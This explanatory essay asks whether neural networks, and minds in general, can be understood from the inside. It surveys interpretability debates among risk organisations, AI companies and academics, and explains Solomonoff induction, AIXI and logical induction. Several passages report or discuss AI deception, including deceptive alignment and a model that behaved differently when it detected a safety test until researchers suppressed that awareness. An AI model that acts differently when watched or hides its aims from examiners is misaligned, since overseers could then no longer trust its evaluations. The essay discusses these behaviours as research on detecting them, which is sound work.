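# Can minds be understood from the inside? The dispute over a white-box science of intelligence

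## What it means to understand a mind from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to find the internal mechanisms by which a trained neural network computes its outputs. The field exists because the people who build today's AI systems mostly cannot explain how those systems work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, in a passage that Reece (2025) quoted on his blog. He hoped for a tool like a very precise medical scanner that would reveal a model's inner workings in full. People who study AI disagree about whether such understanding is possible, for one system or for minds of every kind, and about whether it can arrive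 before AI becomes dangerous.

### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input, such as a sentence or a photograph, first becomes a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms the list, each layer turning the previous list into a new one. To produce each number in the new list, a layer multiplies every incoming number by its own factor, adds up the products and usually applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. For example, if the incoming numbers are 3 and 2 and the factors are 0.5 and −0.25, the total is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

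The factors are the network's weights, which normally don't change between inputs once the network is trained. The result, 1, is an activation, a number the network computes while processing a particular input. The last layer's numbers are the output. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, they give a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next.

A large model has billions of weights, and nobody picks them by hand. They start out more or less random. Developers run examples through the network, measure its error with a formula of their choosing, and adjust the weights to make the error smaller. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, gives a short account of how. An algorithm called backpropagation works out the direction in which to change all the weights so that performance improves fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient. Gradient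 descent, the standard training method, moves the weights a small step that way, runs backpropagation again, and repeats this until performance stops improving. For a single weight *w* the step is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *s*

where *s* is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If *s* is 2 and *η* is 0.001, the weight goes down by 0.002.

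Developers choose the arrangement of the layers, the examples, the error formula and the step size, but none of these choices specifies how the finished network is to do its task. Someone who writes a spelling checker by hand can point to the line of code that deals with double letters. A language model also spells well, but nobody wrote a line for that, and whatever produces the correct spelling is somewhere among the trained weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built, since no human designed how they should solve a problem. Some developers would like to choose more than the training procedure. Goodfire's *Intentional design* sets out a plan to use interpretability tools during training to shape what a network learns from each example, though this is a company describing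 its own aim.

### Two senses of "white box"

Engineers call a system a black box when they can see only its inputs and outputs, and a white box when they can also see inside. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read and change every weight and activation. Brains allow no comparable access, and Belrose based an argument for optimism on this difference. Brain scanners pick up coarse signals such as blood flow, she pointed out, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents therefore have to shape a child from the outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and the child may do the opposite of what they want, whereas developers can run gradient descent on the whole network. Belrose thought this method almost impossible to trick. A secret plan to kill people would not improve an AI's score in training, she argued, so training would almost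 surely make the plan less likely.

Later in 2023, Belrose and Quintin Pope made the white-box argument again in a joint essay, "AI is easy to control". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about advanced AI, replied after what he admitted was only a skim. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) objected that there is a "huge gap" between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. He agreed that having the weights was a reason for hope, but said the slow pace of interpretability research undermined it. Pope answered in the comments, with some irritation, that Soares had missed the point and that the claim had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He said that optimising a system directly, through its internals, controls it better than working on it from outside, even if the person running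 the optimiser has no idea how the system functions.

The two men were talking about different things, understanding and control, and either can exist without the other. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, and astronomers can fully explain an eclipse but cannot delay it. Soares's reading is understandable, though, because Belrose had written in September that people can both analyse and manipulate computer programs however they want "at essentially no cost". Manipulating a trained network is fairly easy, but researchers find it hard to analyse why it does what it does.

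Pope and Soares disagree about what optimisation achieves, as well as about terminology. Gradient descent reduces the error on the examples that developers supply. Pope thinks human values are easy for a network to learn and act on, so an AI would hold them before it became capable enough to destroy civilisation. Soares expects an AI to care about things that match human wishes in the narrow conditions of training but diverge from them once conditions and the AI's abilities change. A developer who can adjust the network but cannot explain it can judge between these views only by observing the network's behaviour.

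White-box access to a system means being able to read and change its every weight and activation, even if no one understands them. White-box understanding means knowing how the system's internal parts produce its behaviour, well enough to predict what it will do in new situations.

### Four levels of understanding

Having access is far from having a science of minds, and people who argue about "understanding" AI often mean different points in the range between them. It helps to distinguish four of these points.

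The lowest level is access to the parts. A developer can pause a language model partway through its calculation, change an activation from 1 to 0, resume the calculation and see whether the next word changes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the developer to a physicist who could measure and move every atom in the universe. The readings are exact and the experiments repeat perfectly, which is not possible in most sciences. Yet researchers who know every part and connection still don't know how the whole model works.

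The next level up is understanding the mechanism of a single behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. If a language model correctly continues "the keys to the cabinet" with "are", an account of the mechanism would identify the activations that encode that "keys" is plural, the later step that uses them, and the weights this step uses to make "are" more probable than "is". From this account, a researcher would also know where to intervene to make the model write "is" instead. Williams and colleagues consider this support for intervention a main virtue of mechanistic explanations.

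The third level is a predictive account of a whole system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the simple example of an idealised pendulum, whose position at every later moment can be calculated from one equation and the starting conditions. Anyone can find out what a network does with a given input by running it, but developers cannot try every situation it will meet. They lack a description shorter than the network itself from which they could work out its behaviour in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore tie understanding to compression, with the caveat that a shorter description may explain nothing, as a zip file is hardly easier to understand than the document it came from.

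White-box understanding, as defined above, belongs at this third level, and the field is some way from it. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which surveys the evidence. According to the extract in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, even developers often struggle to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities and behave as they do.

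The highest level is a theory of minds in general, which would cover every system with general intelligence, including brains and AI designs that nobody has built yet. Aerodynamics is similarly broad, since the same principles explain the lift on a gull's wing and on an airliner's. Soares writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that AI researchers once hoped for a working theory of cognition but did not get one. Most people in the field have since given up on that goal and turned to training ever larger networks. He does credit mechanistic interpretability with helping to lay the foundations for a future science of artificial minds.

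Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A perfect account of how a model processes "the keys to the cabinet" would not explain how it does arithmetic, jokes or lies. A theory that fits every system so far may also fail on a new kind. Soares points to Newton's mechanics, which had a great deal of experimental support but broke down at high energies. He expects humanity's first theory of artificial cognition to face a similar test when AI systems become far more capable than those it was based on.

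### Marr's three levels

In work published in 1982, David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed a different set of three levels for describing any machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, including how the machine represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level covers the physical system that carries out the procedure. For example, a machine might compute the sum of 47 and 38. Its procedure may be the one children learn, adding column by column and carrying the 1, or it may be counting up from 47. Its hardware may be pencil and paper, an abacus or a chip.

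Marr's levels describe the same machine in different ways, whereas the four levels above measure how much anyone knows. In a neural network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the multiplications by weights, and the chips that perform them, at the implementation level, where researchers know essentially everything. The gaps in their knowledge are at the other two levels. The procedure matters a great deal for prediction, because many procedures can do the same task. Two networks might add all two-digit numbers correctly, one by carrying and the other by looking up stored answers, and nobody would see a difference until the networks were given a three-digit number.

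Williams and colleagues think researchers should not look for one correct level at which to explain a network. In biology, mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is one step in the explanation of a brain circuit, and is itself explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. Which level matters most depends on the researcher's goal, and detecting deception may require a different description from controlling outputs. A good low-level description also may not lead to a good higher-level one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that physicists do not generally know whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from those of particle physics.

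### Possible, and in time?

The dispute involves two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether full understanding is possible at all, meaning a predictive account of a whole AI system or even a theory of minds in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful answer the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. According to this principle, humans can understand the procedures that networks learn, where those procedures work on new cases as well as on the training examples. They call the principle a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true.

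The other question is whether enough understanding will come in time. *The Urgency of Interpretability by Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a podcast's summary of Amodei's essay, presents this as a race to understand AI systems before they grow too powerful and complex. Enough may be much less than a complete understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation might be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system may require a much more precise one. A person can therefore believe that complete understanding is impossible and still expect enough of it to come in time.

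| | Enough understanding comes in time | It comes too late or never |
|---|---|---|
| **Full understanding is possible** | Research reaches the goal, or gets close enough, before AI becomes dangerous | The science would succeed eventually, but dangerous AI arrives first |
| **Full understanding is impossible** | Partial insight turns out to be sufficient for safety | AI systems stay opaque in the ways that matter |

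Here an alarmist is someone in the right-hand column who also sees grave danger in being there. Other people apply this label, and few would choose it for themselves. A research optimist is someone in the left-hand column, who expects research to yield enough understanding in time. Both labels mainly concern when understanding will come, and neither settles whether a person thinks it is possible. Soares, the clearest case, thinks people probably can figure out what is going on inside AI systems, but he is alarmed because he expects the insights to make AI more capable before they make it safe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, is similarly alarmed but starts from the opposite premise, that humans could have no direct insight into a mind more intelligent than their own and so could never be certain that it posed no threat.

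Alarmists must also assume that safety depends on understanding, a premise the grid leaves out. Pope rejects it. If direct optimisation keeps AI under control whether or not anyone knows how the system works, he would have no special reason to worry even if interpretability failed completely. He and Belrose have called their side "AI optimists", but their optimism is about control. Someone who shares it can still doubt that anyone will ever understand these systems, and would then be neither an alarmist nor a research optimist.

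Several commenters on Soares's post complained that the words "optimist" and "pessimist" confuse a forecast with a temperament. One noted that a person can think disaster likely and still be cheerful and hopeful, and that because cheerfulness is generally a good trait, people come to treat the favourable forecast as the better one to hold.

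## What risk organisations, AI companies and academics say

Where people work is a poor guide to what they expect from interpretability. Two of the best-known AI pessimists want somebody to spend a billion dollars on it, while the head of another risk organisation wants the field to shrink. Researchers at two leading AI companies disagree about whether to aim for complete understanding. Some of these people have changed their plans in the past few years.

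### Risk organisations

During the 2010s Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend), disagreed with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about which kind of AI researchers should try to make safe. One kind was "messy" AI, which nobody designs in detail and which is instead found by a search method such as gradient descent. The other was AI that people would build on principles they understood, such as the mathematics of probability.

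MIRI's researchers preferred principles, because they thought that confusion about intelligence usually clears up once somebody works out the procedure behind it. Minimax, an old method for playing board games, is an example. A minimax program considers each move, assumes that the opponent will give the strongest reply, and picks the move that leaves it best off. People could have discovered this by paying attention to their own thinking during a game, and anyone who builds the program knows why it moves as it does. MIRI wanted a similar account of reasoning in general. On this view, training a network to do the reasoning only hides the confusion inside the network. Nate Soares confirmed at the time that these were close to some of his own main intuitions.

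Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning might be as messy as biology, and he thought that safety researchers, a small minority in AI, could not expect to out-invent everyone else. He therefore looked for a general way to turn whatever technique worked best into an aligned system of about equal power or, failing that, for a clear demonstration that some obstacle made this impossible. Both he and MIRI expected advanced AI to gather resources and deceive its operators by default, but only MIRI's plan needed a theory of reasoning.

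AI companies went on to build the messy kind. By 2023 Soares complained that AI had stopped being a science of minds, and he set a demanding standard for making it one again. Researchers would write programs by hand that do some of what only trained networks can do now, and would predict a system's odd failures before any test revealed them. Several teams with those abilities would offer competing theories of how AI minds change as they grow. A developer would have to understand a system in full detail before asking for a licence to make it more capable. Soares did not expect any of this to happen. He thought regulators would face many companies, each with its own reassuring story, and would be unable to tell a real solution from a false one. His first recommendation was to stop, and his fallback was to revive the science of minds.

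Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made their case to a wider public in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its chapter on interpretability is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the online supplement *Resources for Chapter 11*. A review in Lawfare says the two men compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into behaviour.

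They nevertheless call themselves fans of interpretability research in another part of the supplement, *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* They recall advising a major philanthropic foundation, a decade earlier, to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way to, and say they would give the same advice today. They guess that the field has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it needs to go, a range so wide that it can only be an impression. Their standard is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained exactly what each number in it meant, and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed one.

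One result from Transluce, an independent research lab, did impress Yudkowsky. Its researchers asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it answered 9.11. They found that some of the strongest activations, especially on the word "bigger", were related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky strongly praised the work because he had never before seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. He added that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program.

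Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that reading an AI's thoughts would be enough, even if it worked. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* they ask what researchers would do after catching a dangerous thought. Developers could train the AI until it stopped setting off the detector, but they do not trust that to fix the problem. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* makes the same point about warning signs in general, which are useful only to people who know how to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares think interpretability would help alignment enormously but would not fully solve it.

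Dan Hendrycks also worries about AI but draws the opposite conclusion about funding. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2025 he and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They judge the returns from more than a decade of work "roughly nonexistent", and think a description short enough for a person to grasp would leave out too much of a huge model. They advise cutting resources for mechanistic research and planning on the assumption that it will fail.

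Hendrycks still supports looking inside models, but he favours representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity spread over many neurons rather than tracing individual neurons or circuits. He says his group has used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The method requires white-box access but much less white-box understanding than mechanistic interpretability does. Hendrycks judges success by whether a model measurably meets a safety objective, even if no one can explain the model part by part.

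Others who worry about AI risk have had the same argument. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, calls interpretability a poor tool against deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well only to hide other goals. It also warns that successful interpretability could help make AI more capable, and considers conceptual advances more urgent. One reader replied that interpretability was the "clear best bet" for a more principled understanding of deep learning, and that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. The reader conceded that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the subject.

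### AI companies

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Yudkowsky and Soares recount the episode in the supplement to their book. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated the claim to the US Senate, later admitted it was untrue. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since acknowledged how little anyone understands current systems, but the companies differ over what to do about it.

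Anthropic has made the most prominent promise. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei said he wanted a kind of brain scan for models, with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to manipulation and many other problems. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic set itself an earlier target, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

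Amodei also wrote in the essay that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. On that timeline, the scanner he was confident about could come years after the systems he most wanted to examine. He acknowledged this danger but thought partial progress would still help. His optimism drew on recent work, including an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams had to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

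Later in 2025 Anthropic used such tools on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test, which made the test results hard to interpret. Researchers suppressed this awareness with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers applied to the model's activations, to observe how the model behaved without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites this as a prime example of pragmatic interpretability, because the intervention was useful although nobody had fully explained the mechanism. Anthropic has a stake in both approaches, since it also does research on tracing circuits, which has the more ambitious aim of following a model's reasoning step by step.

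Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more confident than Amodei. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* asks whether researchers can build the necessary tools before companies deploy superintelligent models widely, and answers "I believe we can". These tools are methods for understanding how a model's internal representations form and for tracing problems to their causes. Goodfire sells such tools, so it has an obvious interest in this forecast.

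Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced in March 2025 that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, until then its leading method for splitting activations into nameable features, after disappointing results. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had turned over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to pragmatic interpretability, and urged researchers who shared the team's goals to consider doing the same. The team said that it was disappointed with progress on the ambitious programme, both its own and other people's, and that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as large models acting on their own in complicated settings and reasoning at length.

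Researchers following the new approach start with a goal that would help make advanced AI go well, then pick a proxy task that they can measure today and that should track progress towards that goal. For example, they might try to find a hidden aim that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model, or predict which change of instructions will stop an unwanted behaviour. They try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. *A Pragmatic Vision* sets a different standard of success from Soares's or Yudkowsky's, because it gives little weight to an elegant account of a circuit that does no better on the task than a well-worded question.

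Nanda also no longer accepts the usual argument for using interpretability to detect deception. According to that argument, a cunning AI can fake good behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts, so people must look inside to know whether it is aligned. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he says that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and then assume without justification that interpretability would meet it. He still thinks the field is useful, and has suggested that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, provided that other methods filled the gaps.

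Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks it is still worth trying to understand neural networks fully, despite claims that this ambitious programme is dead. In 2024 he said it was "quite accurate" to say that people don't understand how neural networks work. In 2025 he gave two reasons for pursuing full understanding, as a personal opinion and not as OpenAI's position. The first is that complete explanations would settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming. The second is that they should apply more widely, since the AI that eventually matters will probably look very different from today's, and a fix that nobody understands may stop working without warning.

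Gao measures success by how well an explanation holds up under increasingly strict tests. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, but he thinks this shows that the field has a clear way to measure progress. He also thinks a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, is achievable. He allows that fully understanding networks might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. His disagreement with Nanda's team is partly about how to judge whether a method is promising. Gao would keep working on methods that look weak today if they might succeed in the long run, whereas Nanda's team wants evidence of usefulness much earlier.

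Some engineers don't consider opacity a pressing problem. John Carmack, a programmer who runs a start-up aiming to build general AI, signed the Andreessen Horowitz statement. He later said that he had not proofread it and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". His remark is close to the view that a system is good enough if it passes its tests, although he didn't argue that tests are sufficient. Amodei gives a reason to doubt that they are when he writes that looking for deceit by questioning the AI is a bit like finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

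In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They say they chose it because the AI safety community has no single standard argument to answer. As the title indicates, they think predictions of AI catastrophe can't be tested. Someone could accept this criticism of the case for danger whatever they think about whether people can understand neural networks.

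### Academics

University researchers tend to ask what a science of neural networks should look like, and they also disagree. In their 2026 paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues look for mathematical laws of the training process, like those of physics. They call this approach learning mechanics. Williams and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen see gaps in the field's concepts and want philosophers as permanent partners in the research, to help clarify its terms and make its methods sound.

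Barez and colleagues are more interested in how many different projects are called interpretability. Their survey has authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups, and Yoshua Bengio is among its senior advisers. It divides the field into six orientations. The last two columns below give their own judgements of how well each orientation works on large models and on a model that tries to deceive its examiners.

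| Orientation | Aim | Sign of success | Scales to large models | Withstands deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety measures without complete understanding | Performance on proxy tasks | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the network | Explanations that match the computation and predict activity | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explaining how abilities form during training | Measurable transitions that coincide with new mechanisms | Low | Unknown |
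| Across time | Predicting and shaping what training will produce | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Agreement between self-reports and actual mechanisms | High | Low |
| Automated | Using AI to analyse networks at scale | Coverage and accuracy of the analysis | Medium | Low |

The ratings help explain why Gao and Nanda favour different approaches. Barez and colleagues rate ambitious interpretability best against deception, but say that its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings and may not carry over to the most advanced models. Pragmatic methods already work on those models, but they aren't designed to give explanations that could rule out a hidden aim. The high rating for ambitious work is based on what a complete explanation would offer, and nobody has one for a large model. Barez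 and colleagues recommend choosing according to the goal and the resources available. They leave open how to divide money and people among the six approaches, which they say technical research alone cannot settle.

Surveys of expert opinion show how researchers outside interpretability think about AI risk, but they give only indirect evidence about whether minds can be understood from the inside. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 replies. The respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that might escape control.

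Field asked people how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, the widest gap on any of the survey's nine statements. On the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The people least worried about these risks were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival.

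Field's survey included no statement about whether people could understand AI systems from the inside. Someone who sees AI as a tool with a dependable off switch has less reason to demand an explanation of it, but that is an inference from the answers. The results are also uncertain. Only ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme Field belonged to. Only 27% of respondents thought existing machine-learning methods could produce general AI that outdoes the best human scientists, and that share may well have changed since the paper appeared in January 2025. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of NeurIPS authors. By Field's account, roughly 40% of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI progress would lead to a catastrophic outcome.

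### Where people stand on the two questions

Few of these people have directly answered the opening section's two questions, whether full understanding is possible and whether enough of it will come in time, so the entries below are partly interpretation. Only Soares and Yudkowsky clearly expect understanding to come too late. Nobody in the table is sure that both answers are yes, though the company Goodfire comes close.

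| Person | Is full understanding possible? | Will enough come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Probably | No, unless AI development stops |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Very hard, and the field has barely started | No, at the current pace |
| Dan Hendrycks | Doubtful for explanations built from small parts | Safety can advance without it, through the study of larger patterns |
| Dario Amodei | Bets on a reliable "brain scan" by 2030 to 2035 | Uncertain, because powerful AI may come first |
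| Neel Nanda | No longer his team's aim | Partial insight will help, but will not reliably expose deception |
| Leo Gao | Perhaps, and worth a large bet | Expects much progress within a few years, with no guarantee |
| John Carmack | Accepts that AI is still opaque | Does not care much about the issue |

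## Is there a general theory of intelligence to be found?

At its strongest, MIRI's hope for a principled account of reasoning is that every general intelligence follows principles compact enough to write down. If so, people could know a good deal about a new mind before looking inside it. One candidate for such a theory already exists, and its central formula fits on one line.

### Predicting by weighing every program

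Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop at which AI began as a field, published a general method of prediction in 1964. Imagine someone who sees a string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the next symbol. Solomonoff's method takes every computer program whose output begins with that string and treats each one as a hypothesis about where the string comes from. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, which is the chance of producing exactly that program with ℓ tosses of a coin. Every extra bit halves the weight, so short programs count for most. The total weight behind a string *x* is

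$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p*. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is the share of the weight that belongs to programs continuing with 0:

$$P(0 \mid x) = \frac{M(x0)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

Suppose the string so far is 0101 and, to keep the sum small, that only three programs fit it. The lengths here are invented.

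| Program | Length | Weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 5 bits | 8/256 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 0s forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 1s forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 |

The programs that continue with 0 have a combined weight of 9/256, against 1/256 for the other, so the method gives 0 a probability of 90%. If a 0 appears, the third program drops out. The remaining two predict different symbols after that, and 1 now has a probability of 8/9. The real calculation involves infinitely many programs, but learning works the same way, by eliminating hypotheses that fail.

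Shane Legg, later a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, started from this method. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) writes that the method rapidly learns to make the best possible predictions for any sequence a computer can generate.

### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to choice. His imaginary agent, AIXI, deals with its environment in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*, and this continues until a final cycle *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action:

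$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's and adds up the weights of all programs *q* that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly these observations and rewards. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end. The maximums and sums alternate, one pair for each future cycle, with the maximum selecting the agent's best action and the sum averaging over the environment's possible responses. Minimax, the board-game method that MIRI's researchers admired, has the same structure but uses the opponent's strongest reply instead of the average.

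Suppose, for example, that one cycle remains and two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far. Under the first, with weight 8/256, the left button gives 1 point and the right button gives nothing. Under the second, with weight 1/256, the right button gives 10 points and the left gives nothing. Multiplying each reward by its program's weight gives 8/256 for the left button and 10/256 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button even though the first program is eight times as probable.

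Hutter considers AIXI the first complete mathematical theory of rational intelligence. He proved that no other agent can do at least as well in every environment and better in some. He answers the objection that intelligence is too complicated for a formula by pointing out that repeatedly applying the rule *z* → *z*² + *c* produces endlessly intricate fractals. He concedes that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy, and makes his claim only for ideal rational behaviour.

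### Why no computer can run either one

Solomonoff's method requires running programs to find the ones that fit the data. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. If a computer kept trying more programs and running them for longer, its estimates would eventually settle on the right values, but nobody could tell how far off they still were. AIXI contains Solomonoff's sum, so it has the same problem.

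A second proof in Legg's paper shows that for any predictor a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence in which the predictor gets every symbol wrong. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts after seeing the earlier symbols. Since Solomonoff's method learns every sequence that a computer can generate, no computer can run the method.

Hutter also designed a version that computers can run in principle, which considers only programs up to ℓ bits long and runs each for a limited time *t*. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he estimated that the computation takes on the order of *t* × 2^ℓ steps. If ℓ is 100, about the length of a dozen typed characters, 2^ℓ exceeds 10^30. Looser approximations have learned small games by trial and error without being given the rules, including noughts and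 crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker. Hutter calls AIXI more a definition than an algorithm. It resembles the theoretical maximum efficiency of a heat engine, which no real engine reaches and which does not explain how real engines work.

### Reasoning when time is short

Ordinary probability theory doesn't account for the limited time real reasoners have. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian, someone who obeys the laws of probability exactly, must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a sensible person who hasn't worked out the digit would give it a 10% chance.

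The team, which worked at MIRI and included Soares, proposed treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives the claim 30% has to buy or sell shares at 30 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with limited tolerance for losses can use an efficient strategy to make unlimited profits by trading at these prices. A strategy is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

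Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every *n*. A trader could sell one share for each digit, pay out $1 on about one in ten, and gain an average of 20 cents a share forever. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way indefinitely, so its prices must approach 10 cents unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard, and proved that many other desirable properties follow from it. For instance, the algorithm learns to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, and in the limit it outdoes Solomonoff's method in a precise sense. The team also acknowledged that the algorithm wastes resources and doesn't choose what to think about, and that its guarantees apply only in the long run, which may take a very long time to reach. They called their account "theoretically interesting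 but ultimately impractical".

The theory is partial, but it is encouraging for people who expect good reasoning to have a compact core, because so much follows from a single condition. MIRI also had a practical motive. In a document published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, one of MIRI's researchers doubted that people could make an AI's abstract reasoning reliable without a principled understanding of it.

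### Must every general mind work the same way?

AIXI and logical induction are ideals, and an actual mind might work quite differently. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, addresses actual minds in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He grants that human thinking looks complex and messy, but offers two analogies for why one principle might underlie it.

Some abilities are all or nothing, and some have only one correct form. Turing-completeness is an example of the first kind, because a Turing-complete system can carry out any calculation that any computer can, given enough memory and time, while a system that falls just short cannot. Probability theory is an example of the second, because only one set of rules for a person's degrees of belief meets a few reasonable demands.

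Ruthenis argues that the world is too big to fit inside a mind that is part of it, so a mind has to work with summaries, such as the pressure of a gas instead of the positions of its molecules. Because a mind cannot know in advance which summaries it will need, Ruthenis thinks any general mind must be able to build new ones of any kind and make plans with them, as people do.

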